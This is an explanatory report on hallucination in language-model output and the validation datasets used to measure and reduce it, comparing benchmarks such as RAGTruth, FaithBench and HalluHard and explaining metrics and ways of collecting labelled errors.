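# Validation Datasets for Detecting and Reducing Hallucination in Generated Text

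## What hallucination is and what a validation dataset can do about it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It does not check these predictions against the world or a document the user has pasted in, so it can produce a sentence that reads well but is wrong. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for generated content that is false, or that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. A validation dataset is a set of held-out examples, typically prompts and outputs in which someone has already marked the errors. Developers use it to make decisions about a model or the software that checks the model.

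*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was a favorable word for filling in detail that an image lacks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how its meaning then changed. Translation researchers used it for output unrelated to the source sentence, and summarization researchers used it for any words the article does not support. It came to cover ordinary factual mistakes as models grew more general. The older meanings are still in use, so two papers that both report "hallucination" may have counted different things.

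### False, contradicted, unmentioned

Suppose someone asks a model to summarize a short passage that Ji and colleagues use as an example. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014. The model produces this:

> The first outbreak of Ebola came in 2014. The FDA approved the first vaccine against the disease in 2021. Merck sells the vaccine under the name Ervebo.

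| Statement | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola first broke out in 2014 | Yes | No: doctors recorded outbreaks in 1976 |
| The FDA approved the vaccine in 2021 | No: the source has 2019 | No |
| Merck sells it as Ervebo | No: the source never mentions this | Yes |

Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source the user told the model to work from, whether or not that source is right. The outbreak sentence is faithful but false because it repeats a mistake in the passage it summarizes. The Ervebo sentence is true but, on a strict reading, unfaithful. An answer can even be correct while contradicting its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer says 1998.

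People disagree most about sentences like the one on Ervebo. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They argued that added background knowledge is acceptable when it is true, since a good sports report also draws on what its writer knows about the game. Their own numbers are a warning against relying on this: over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. (Those were the summarizers of 2020, so the figure itself has aged.)

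*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of hallucination, which includes details that are true but unsupported by the source. The corpus consists of texts that six models generated from documents placed in the prompt. Its annotators marked true but unsupported details as hallucinations because models often get unsupported details wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. They also gave these spans (a span is the exact run of words marked as an error) an extra tag, so that anyone using a more lenient definition can remove them. This seems the better design, since the tag takes little work to add and keeps both definitions available.

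Researchers classify these errors as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic" hallucinations, but they define the terms differently. In the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, which includes content the input does not support, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. The Ervebo sentence is therefore extrinsic under the survey's definitions and intrinsic under those in *HalluLens*.

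Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and the model gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is outdated but not a hallucination by their definition. It would count as one under the scheme in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Plain descriptions such as "false", "contradicted" and "unmentioned" avoid this conflict between definitions.

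Liu and colleagues give an example in which a passage in the prompt puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might mark this answer as a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone building an evaluation specify what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the world), how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without these specifications, a claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no definite meaning.

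### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning practitioners use training data to adjust a model's internal numbers. They use validation data to make the choices that training leaves open, such as which version to keep, how to word a prompt, or how readily a checker should flag text. They use test data for a final measurement after making all those choices.

Developers need separate validation and test data because the best score among several options is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a prompt on 100 validation questions, and each wording would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 points in either direction, and if these errors are independent across wordings, the best of the 20 will score near 87%. The winning prompt is no better than the others, and the developer needs fresh questions to find that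 out. Even a published "test set" becomes validation data for any team that uses its scores to pick a model.

*LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detection, reports that RAGTruth has 15,090 training items and 2,700 test items. These make up the whole corpus, so validation data has to come from the training set. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) sets aside a fifth of the training data for validation and splits it by source document, not by answer. RAGTruth has six answers to every prompt, so a random split would put some answers to a passage in training and others in validation, and the detector would be validated on text it had already partly learned.

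A validation set can also be too small to guide choices reliably. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) converted nine collections of annotated text to one format and set aside five examples from each, 45 in total. They then used a program to optimize the prompt of a detector built on GPT-5-mini with these examples. The detector's average F1, a detection score between 0 and 1, went from 0.498 to 0.497. Its score improved on summaries but fell from 0.402 to 0.364 on open questions, probably because the optimizer had fitted the prompt to quirks of the few examples it had.

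### What one item contains

An item from Niu and colleagues has all the usual parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A question about how to prepare for an ultrasound |
| Source | Retrieved passages, with 20 to 32 weeks as the time for good 3D pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones |
| Model output | Advice that includes scheduling a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" |
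| Label | The quoted words, marked as an evident conflict with the source |
| Evidence | The source's wording about 24 to 30 weeks, set beside the output's wording |

The output makes a slight error by applying the word "best" to the weeks for good pictures. Without the evidence, a later reader could hardly tell whether the annotators were right to mark it as an error.

Huang and Lane use a simpler format, with a question, context, response, and list of hallucinated spans. Where the original prompt had no source, they used GPT-5 to retrieve one so that a detector could check the response against it. Labels can also cover a whole sentence or answer instead of a span. These take less work to produce, but the developer then has to find the error.

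Other datasets contain only prompts and reference answers, and the developer collects the outputs. These datasets are suited to comparing new models, because a stored answer from the 2023 version of GPT-4 is evidence only about that version. Datasets of stored outputs with labels are mainly useful for building and testing detectors.

### From a dataset to fewer errors

Measuring hallucination does not by itself reduce it. A team that finds hallucinations in 12% of its model's answers can lower that rate only if the finding changes a decision the team makes.

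The simplest decision a validation dataset can inform is which model or setting to use. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, GPT-4 produced 48 answers with a hallucination out of 989, and Llama-2-7B-chat produced 510. Switching from Llama-2-7B-chat to GPT-4 would alone have removed most of the errors. But the data have to come from the task the model will be used for. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on questions (48 against 75) but worse on descriptions of businesses from structured data (290 against 272, out of 1,033) and on news summaries (74 against 54, out of 943). These models are now outdated, but the ranking of newer models can change between tasks just as easily.

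A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a detector that marks outputs as hallucinated or not, so that the system can block, replace or correct them. The developer then uses the dataset to tune the detector. Niu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth's labels and used it to choose between two answers, from Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, for each of 450 test prompts. When answers were picked at random, 52.4% contained a hallucination. Picking the answer with fewer flagged spans reduced this to 41.1%, and accepting only answers with no flagged spans reduced it to 19.3%.

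The strict rule returned nothing for 122 of the 450 prompts, because neither candidate was free of flags. Those were presumably the harder prompts, and some of the improvement in that last figure must come from skipping them. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the candidates, the strict rule lost only two prompts and cut the rate from 9.8% to 4.8%.

Developers can also use the labels to train the generating model, by rewarding outputs without errors or penalizing the words that are wrong. Span labels are especially useful for this because they mark those words. Examples used for training can no longer validate the model, so developers need a separate held-out set to check whether training removed false statements or just made the answers shorter and vaguer.

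### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Detectors make two kinds of mistake, missed errors and false alarms, and the standard metrics measure both. For example, a detector might check 100 outputs, of which 20 contain a hallucination. It flags 25 outputs, and 15 of those flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct | 10 | 70 | 80 |
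| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

Accuracy would be a poor guide here. The detector is right on 85 outputs out of 100, but a detector that never flags anything would still be right on 80.

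F1 has its own weakness, since it depends on prevalence, the share of examples that contain a hallucination. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.33 when 20% of the examples are hallucinated and 0.95 when 91% are. An F1 score therefore means little without the score a detector would get by flagging everything in the same dataset. One of the summary collections that Huang and Lane use has labelled errors in 91% of its items. PsiloQA, a detector that flags far too much, scored 0.906 there at the sentence level, but 0.092 on RAGTruth's summaries, where errors are rare.

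Detection scores also depend on whether the unit is a whole response or individual words. The detector that Niu and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.787 for identifying responses that contained a hallucination and 0.527 for identifying the hallucinated words.

Most detectors give each output a score and flag it as hallucinated if the score passes a chosen threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank outputs, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

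In the example there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The flags determine the order of 1,100 of them: 15 × 70 = 1,050 are in the right order and 5 × 10 = 50 are in the wrong order. The order of the other 500 depends on the scores within the flagged and unflagged groups. The AUROC could therefore range from 0.66 to 0.97, so a mediocre ranking and an excellent one can have the same precision and recall. A developer also cannot tell from a high AUROC where to put the threshold.

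### What makes a result robust

These numbers are worth acting on only if the labels are right, the detector cannot score well by using a shortcut, and the results hold for other prompts, models and tasks. Published datasets violate each of these conditions.

Wrong labels can greatly inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues tested one detector on answers from TRIVIA+, their collection of long-document questions. Its F1 was 0.692 against human labels but 0.929 against a language model's labels, because the detector used much the same prompt as the labelling model and repeated its mistakes. Human labels can also be wrong. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify 2,524 human-marked spans that their GPT-5-mini detector had missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of the misses to labelling errors. No expert checked that classification, so the percentage is rough.

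Detectors can learn shortcuts when the errors in their training data are artificial. HaluEval, an older dataset, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was told to write. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on its examples reached an F1 of 0.996. The same method reached 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The errors in those two datasets come from models that were not told to answer wrongly. The datasets differ in other ways, including size, but the near-perfect score on HaluEval suggests that deliberately wrong answers have a recognizable style, which a detector can learn without learning to check facts.

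Even a detector trained on natural errors may fail under distribution shift, when the test examples differ from the training examples. In Huang and Lane's tests, the RAGTruth detector had a span-level F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.323 on those of FaithBench, another human-annotated dataset. GPT-5-mini, prompted without special training, scored 0.541 on RAGTruth and 0.387 on FaithBench. A team that compared the two only on RAGTruth would have chosen the one that does worse on FaithBench.

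## Choosing an existing dataset that matches the writing task

The same family of models can hallucinate rarely on one dataset and often on another. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, working without web search, hallucinated in as little as 1% of their claims on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers. On their own benchmark, HalluHard, the rate for GPT-5-thinking without search averaged 64.8%. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard includes questions about obscure research papers and requires citations for factual claims. A hospital couldn't use either figure to estimate how often the model will misreport a patient's notes, because neither test gave the model any notes to work from.

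The choice of dataset depends on whether the model writes from memory (what it retained from training), from a web search, or from a source that the user supplies, and on whether it writes a short answer or a long text.

To test short answers from memory, developers can use sets of factual questions with one correct answer each, such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. Some of these sets are too easy for models with web search. GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's items are probably faulty, so a better model could hardly score higher. Short questions are also a weak guide to accuracy in long texts, where the model selects which facts to include and one prompt can produce dozens of claims.

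When the user supplies a source, the dataset needs to include one too, because how much a model knows doesn't determine whether it will copy the right figure from a table or misread it.

| Dataset | Facts come from | Task and size | Outputs come from | Unit of label | Stored outputs and labels public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Memory or search | Long answers on 38 topics | The model under test | Claim | Users generate their own |
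| HalluHard | Memory or search | Three-turn conversations from 950 opening questions | The model under test | Claim; whole response for code | Users generate their own |
| HalluEntity | Memory | 157 biographies | GPT-3.5 | Named entity | Yes |
| FAVABench | Memory | About 1,000 answers to open questions | Several models | Span | Yes |
| Mu-SHROOM | Memory | Short answers in 14 languages, about 150 of them in English | Several models | Span | Yes |
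| RAGTruth | Supplied source | Answers, business descriptions and news summaries; 2,700 test items | Six models | Span | Yes |
| FaithBench | Supplied source | 750 summaries of 75 passages | Ten models | Span | Yes |
| TRIVIA+ | Supplied source | 3,224 items, answers to questions about a text | Three models | Sentence | Yes |
| FACTS Grounding | Supplied source | Long answers to requests about a document | The model under test | Whole response | No |

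The last column is often enough to choose a dataset. A team that wants to test a detector needs stored outputs with labels. FACTS Grounding doesn't provide these, so it is unsuitable even if its documents closely match the team's own.

### Long texts from memory or search

FActScore, from 2023, has models write biographies. A checking program then splits each biography into single facts and compares them with Wikipedia, so the method works only for people Wikipedia covers. LongFact, from 2024, has prompts on 38 topics, and its checker searches Google instead of relying on Wikipedia.

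Both sets are now mainly of historical interest as tests of strong models. With an error rate of 1%, LongFact can barely distinguish a good model from a better one. This is partly due to the choice of topics, as Fan and colleagues cite research that found more hallucinations about people and things without a Wikipedia page. Old biographies can still serve as labelled examples for a detector. HalluEntity, which follows FActScore's method, consists of biographies by GPT-3.5. By Huang and Lane's count, 22.7% of the words are hallucinated, a rate that a detector will rarely encounter in text from a current model.

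Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to provide questions that stay hard even when the model can search. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from an existing set of verified legal questions. A language model wrote 50 more in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them. In one, a mechanic stands trial for assault, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic had told him the night before that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Is the testimony admissible?
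- **Research (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, early enough for the tested models to have seen them in training. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations and half have more than 1,000.
- **Medicine (250).** These resemble written exam questions, and GPT-5-mini based them on published guidelines such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
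- **Coding (200).** These cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of synchronizing a cluster of computers.

Each conversation begins with an opening question. Another language model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so the tested model writes three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

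In law, research and medicine, a judging program extracts the claims that carry a citation and checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but writes that the benchmark includes time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the benchmark's questions must have answers that do not change over time, so an editor who only looked up the reference would miss the error.

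Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. It marks the response as hallucinated if it finds even one. For example, a call to `pandas.read_jsonl` would count, because the Python library pandas has no function of that name.

These are the rates, in percent, for the two strongest models in the February paper:

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
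|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search has the best average, about 30%, half its rate without search. A software team that went by the average would still choose badly, since GPT-5.2-thinking with search had errors in 15.8% of its coding responses against 29.0% for Opus. Search did not help everywhere either. Opus did slightly worse on code with it, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law. The gap between the two searching models in law is only 2.6 points, on at most 1,500 claims each, which is too small to choose by. (Both companies have released newer models since, so the differences between the columns will probably outlast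 the numbers in them.)

The average is an odd quantity because it combines three shares of claims with one share of responses, and a response can contain many function calls. A team is better off reading the column for its own field and ignoring the average.

The 60% can include true claims, because HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if the model attaches a reference that does not exist or does not support it. A model without search has to recall the reference from memory, which is often harder than recalling the fact. HalluHard also excludes claims without a citation from the calculation. It is therefore a good match for a legal memo or a literature review, where readers rely on the references, but a poor match for an encyclopedia-style answer without references.

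Checking references and content separately shows how much search reduces each kind of error. On research questions, search cut Opus's reference errors from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, both models mostly cited real papers, but GPT-5.2-thinking still misdescribed their contents about half the time. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links that search returned.

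Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages, and GPT cited more research papers. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read. A team that requires primary literature should check whether Opus keeps its advantage when both models cite only those sources.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students annotated more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of reference checks and 87.9% of content checks. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content checks. Given this much disagreement, a difference of two or three points in content errors means little.

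The three-turn format matters most to teams building a chat assistant. In the fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, partly because the models repeated their own errors. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. In coding, the rates fell because conversations usually moved from a broad request ("build this") to a narrow one ("fix this function"). For a product that writes one report per request, the first-turn results are the relevant ones.

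Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, had uneven effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting tested. More reasoning also led to longer answers with more references, and each extra claim could be wrong. Anyone using a published score should check which reasoning setting produced it.

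Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models tended to decline questions about the invented works and guess at the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure works leave enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, a dataset full of nonexistent people and places will make a model look more cautious than it is when asked about a real but obscure subject, such as a little-known local politician.

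### Texts based on a supplied source

RAGTruth covers the widest range of tasks among the datasets that provide a source and labelled outputs. Its outputs answer web-search questions, describe businesses and summarise news. Its labelling rule is strict and doesn't allow additions to the source, even true ones.

The outputs are short, averaging between 124 and 182 words depending on the task, and Huang and Lane calculate that only 3% to 4% of the words are hallucinated. This makes them realistic examples for a detector that has to find one wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

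The business descriptions deserve more attention than they usually get, because much office writing also turns records into prose. Examples include a product page written from a database entry, a letter to a customer from an account history, and a discharge note from a chart. These differ in tone from a restaurant description, but their errors are likely to be similar, such as a wrong number or a detail that the record leaves blank and the model fills in.

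FaithBench covers only summaries. Ten models each summarized the same 75 passages, and annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported spans. They labeled each span unwanted, benign (roughly, an addition a reader would not mind) or questionable. Huang and Lane merged these into a yes-or-no label when they added FaithBench to SHAM-Bench. The original labels are better for a team that accepts harmless background in its summaries.

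FaithBench includes summaries chosen because existing detectors disagreed on them, so that annotators would not spend time on obvious cases. This makes it a hard test for detectors, but its hallucination rates do not represent those of ordinary summaries. About 15% of the words in FaithBench are hallucinated, compared with 3% in RAGTruth's summaries. Of the ten models, GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate and GPT-3.5-Turbo the second lowest, ahead of newer models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B.

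FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, asks a model to answer a request at length using only a supplied document. Chen and colleagues kept their annotation rules for TRIVIA+ close to the FACTS definition. A sentence fails if the document contradicts it or never mentions it, and passes if it is supported or supplementary. Language models judge the FACTS answers, and neither the answers nor the verdicts are public. Developers can use FACTS to compare models, but not to check whether a detector agrees with human readers.

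Google has since published a broader factuality benchmark. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers points out that Google's own model ranks first. It also credits the company for documenting its method, accepting models from other developers and keeping some questions private, which makes it harder to tune a model to them. These measures do more to prevent cheating than to ensure that the benchmark fits a given writing task. A developer could design an honest benchmark around tasks its own model happens to do well, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

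Vectara, a company that works on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, in which a system looks up documents and a model answers from them), runs a ranking that is useful as a second opinion. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes two versions. The original has used the company's own detector since 2023. The newer one covers summaries, question answering and text written from data, and uses a model judge guided by human-annotated examples of hallucination. Vectara has also replaced the dataset behind its main ranking with a larger, harder one meant to challenge GPT-5-generation models, so scores from before and after that change are not comparable, even for the same model.

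SHAM-Bench covers six tasks, but its 6,461 test items are unevenly mixed, so a team still has to choose among them. Summaries make up 56% of the items, and more than half of those summaries, along with all the translations, come from systems built before 2021. These older outputs make up 38% of the collection, although Huang and Lane describe its texts as the work of modern language models. Even among the summaries, the share of hallucinated words is 3% in RAGTruth's set and 47% in the oldest set. A team should use the parts it needs and report results for each separately.

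### Long documents, other languages and other kinds of writing

Few public datasets have both long sources and trustworthy labels. Of the 24 datasets Chen and colleagues compared, only six provide long or retrieved source text. Three of those six are public and have human labels for outputs that models produced while trying to do the task: RAGTruth, part of a collection called Dolly, and Chen and colleagues' own TRIVIA+.

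Most of the sources described as "long" are also fairly short. The longest source in RAGTruth's question set has about 2,800 characters, or some 470 words. TRIVIA+ has sources of up to 94,000 characters, around 16,000 words, but its median source is only as long as the longest in RAGTruth's question set. Most sources are short because an annotator has to read the entire source to be sure that a statement is unmentioned, which can take most of a day for a long document.

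Longer source documents lead to different kinds of errors and require more effort. A one-page article usually gives one figure for the number of injured. A long report may give a provisional figure in the introduction, a corrected one in chapter six and a breakdown in an appendix, so a summary can copy a number accurately and still have the wrong one. A detector tuned on short passages has had little exposure to this kind of error.

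Fewer datasets are available for languages other than English. Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages, but it contains only answers to factual questions, and the English answers average 46 words. *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides plausible but wrong answers and summaries in Persian, which language models generated and people validated. The 12 models tested generally struggled to recognize the errors. Models trained specifically for Persian did no better than the rest, and giving the models the original document helped only partly in the summarization task. Annotators also marked the questions that concern Persian culture, so a team can score those separately.

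PerHalluEval measures how well a model spots planted errors, so it can help a team choose a model to check Persian text. It does not measure how often the same model makes errors when writing Persian.

HalluTruthQA-4K contains 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, each with a model's answer and a verified correct one. Of the model's answers, 1,643 contain a hallucination, and annotators marked the wrong words in these and explained each error. They marked 1,843 spans, so a wrong answer usually has just one error. The dataset is well suited to testing a detector on answers to Arabic questions. It contains no summaries, though, and a detector trained on it may stop after the first error in a long text that has several.

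Anyone who translates an English dataset to save effort has to find the marked words again in the translation, where they may have moved or merged with other words. The translated questions also still cover the topics that English-speaking users ask about.

Existing datasets contain almost no letters or full-length reports. Huang and Lane aimed to combine every available dataset with human-marked spans, and their collection covers six tasks: two kinds of question answering, generating text from data, biographies, summaries and translation. The longest outputs, those in FAVABench, average 278 words, so they can't be used to study how page 15 of a 20-page report contradicts page 3.

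It helps to choose a dataset by where the text's information comes from rather than by its genre. Suppose a tenant gives a model some notes and asks for a letter of complaint. The notes say that the boiler failed on 3 March and that an engineer came twice. The letter says the engineer came three times, and adds that the landlord has broken a particular housing law. The number of visits contradicts the notes, and the nearest public test for that kind of error is RAGTruth's task of writing descriptions from records. The legal claim comes from the model's memory or a search, so HalluHard's legal questions are the nearest match. Testing for both errors takes both datasets, because a model might do well on one and badly on the other.

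Writing that mixes fact and invention poses a different problem, because the usual labels would count invention the user asked for as hallucination. A museum might ask for the imagined diary of a Titanic passenger, in which her name, her cabin-mate and her fear of the dark should be made up but the date of the sinking should be accurate. An annotator following RAGTruth's rules would mark nearly every sentence as unsupported. Before labelling, the museum would have to decide which statements visitors will take as history, perhaps those about the ship, the route, the times and any real people, and check only those. None of the datasets in the table has a rule for this, so the museum would have to write its own.

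### A newsroom that summarizes long reports

A newsroom might want 300-word summaries of audit and public inquiry reports that are typically 80 pages long. The source is in the prompt, and the output is a short piece of continuous prose. This rules out HalluHard, LongFact and the question sets, since they all test what a model can recall or look up.

RAGTruth's news summaries and FaithBench have the right kind of output, but their sources are far too short. At 400 words a page, an 80-page report has 32,000 words, or around 190,000 characters. That is twice the length of the longest text in TRIVIA+ and nearly 70 times that of the longest source in RAGTruth's question set. No dataset in the table has human labels on summaries of documents this long.

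The newsroom can still use the FACTS Grounding and Vectara rankings to cut a dozen models down to two, preferring models that do well on both, because the two organizations have different interests and judges. If it also wants a detector to flag doubtful sentences for an editor, it could compare candidates on FaithBench and on RAGTruth's summaries and go by each candidate's lower score, because a detector that does well only on RAGTruth may have been trained on it.

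The newsroom then needs a test set built from its own reports. Hacks/Hackers argue that benchmarks do not fully capture the messy inputs, deadlines and specialist knowledge involved in newsroom work. The set should include reports with scanned tables, with revised figures, and with the main finding in an annex. Recent reports are better than famous old ones because a model may have been trained on press coverage of a well-known inquiry, and could then produce a correct summary without processing the document properly.

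The editors must also decide what counts as an error. A summary that begins "The report found" attributes everything after it to the report, so true background from the model's memory should count as an error, even where FaithBench's annotators might have called it benign. A separate tag for these additions, like RAGTruth's, would help because a reporter can fix them by moving a sentence, whereas a wrong figure requires a correction.

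The time each check takes limits how many summaries editors can review. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge took around ten hours to check ten answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. If each summary also took about an hour, checking two models' summaries of 30 reports would take about 60 hours, perhaps less if one editor reads each report once and then checks both summaries.

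With 30 reports, the newsroom can detect only a large difference between two models. If one model's summaries contain an error in 12 of the 30 cases and the other's in 5, the gap is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. That is roughly the smallest gap the newsroom could trust. If the counts are 9 and 7, the editors have no good evidence that either model is more accurate, and they can reasonably choose the cheaper one.

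## Collecting prompts and outputs with natural or planted errors

Unlike the newsroom, which already has its source documents, most teams that build their own dataset have to start by collecting prompts. Many prompts produce nothing worth labelling, because the model may refuse, get everything right, or reply too vaguely for any sentence to be false.

### Prompts that draw checkable errors

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, ran into vague replies while collecting data to train a detector. They started from LongFact's 2,280 prompts, which often drew generic answers. A sentence like "the treaty had lasting consequences for the region" gives an annotator nothing to look up. They therefore wrote LongFact++, a set about ten times as large, to get names, dates and references:

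| Kind of prompt | Number | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics | About 20,000 | Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 specific topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a language model wrote 20 questions on each |
| Research with references | About 1,000 | Questions on research topics that ask for references throughout the answer |
| People | 500 | A fixed template, applied to notable people from FActScore |
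| Court cases | 500 | Templates that ask for the facts behind landmark US cases listed on Wikipedia |

They also ended each question by asking for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. This gives a model more chances to make a factual error, for example by naming the wrong judge.

It is harder to decide how obscure the subjects should be. When Obeso and colleagues asked about less famous court cases, the models often refused. A refusal contains no false names or dates for a detector to learn from, so the researchers kept to landmark cases. But models tended to guess about the more obscure artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues used. The right level of obscurity seems to depend on the model and the subject, so a team has to find it by trial. Fifty prompts each about famous, lesser-known and obscure subjects should show whether the model mostly answers,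 hedges or refuses at each level.

The refusals can be dropped from a dataset for training a detector to find false names, where they are useless, but a dataset for comparing models should keep them, because declining to describe an unfamiliar case is better than inventing the facts.

Prompts chosen to draw errors also distort the error rate. A model asked for as many details as possible will probably get more of them wrong than when answering an ordinary question. LongFact++ is a good source of errors, but the share of errors in answers to its prompts is a poor estimate of the share users will see.

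Filtering the questions can distort a dataset. Obeso and colleagues used short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They asked the model each question five times and kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the questions the model gets right only some of the time, which are probably the hardest for a detector.

### Planting errors with a language model

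Once the prompts are ready, a team can either run a model on them and check its outputs for mistakes, or insert mistakes on purpose.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to plant errors in *HaluEval* in two steps. They first instructed it in two different ways to write false answers, to get varied candidates. They then kept the candidate a reader would most easily take for the truth. For example, if the question is when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine and the source gives 2019, the first step might produce "2021" and "the FDA has never approved one", and the second would keep "2021".

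Planting an error takes only a few calls to a model, and the example needs no separate labeling because the developer knows which answer is false. HaluEval's question-answering part has 20,000 answers, half of which contain planted errors.

Labels assigned by asking a model to plant errors can still be wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. Chen and colleagues add that a model told to write something false sometimes writes something true, and that the supposedly correct examples may contain unplanned errors. The larger worry is that the mistakes a model produces on request may differ from those it makes when answering normally.

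HaluEval also has a part with natural errors. Human labellers marked ChatGPT's replies to ordinary user queries, and Li and colleagues report that about 19.5% of the replies contained fabricated, unverifiable information. Criticism of HaluEval usually concerns the part with planted errors.

### Finding natural errors

Collecting natural errors takes a lot of annotation because most outputs have none. At GPT-4's error rate on RAGTruth's questions, annotators would have to read about 4,100 answers to find 200 with errors.

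For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues filtered the questions to reduce how much annotators had to read. They took questions and source texts from five existing collections, which cover trivia, web searches, Covid research and reasoning about paragraphs, and gave them to a large commercial model. They compared each answer with the reference answer using ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share, and kept the questions on which the model scored below 0.1. Two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions. Annotators then read the answers from all three models, none of which had been told to make mistakes.

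Low overlap with the reference answer is only weak evidence of an error. A correct 25-word sentence that includes the one-word reference answer "Ervebo" scores about 0.08 on the most common version of ROUGE, so the question passes the filter. Annotators found a hallucination in 35% of the answers in the final dataset. At that rate, they would still read fewer than 600 answers to find 200 with hallucinations.

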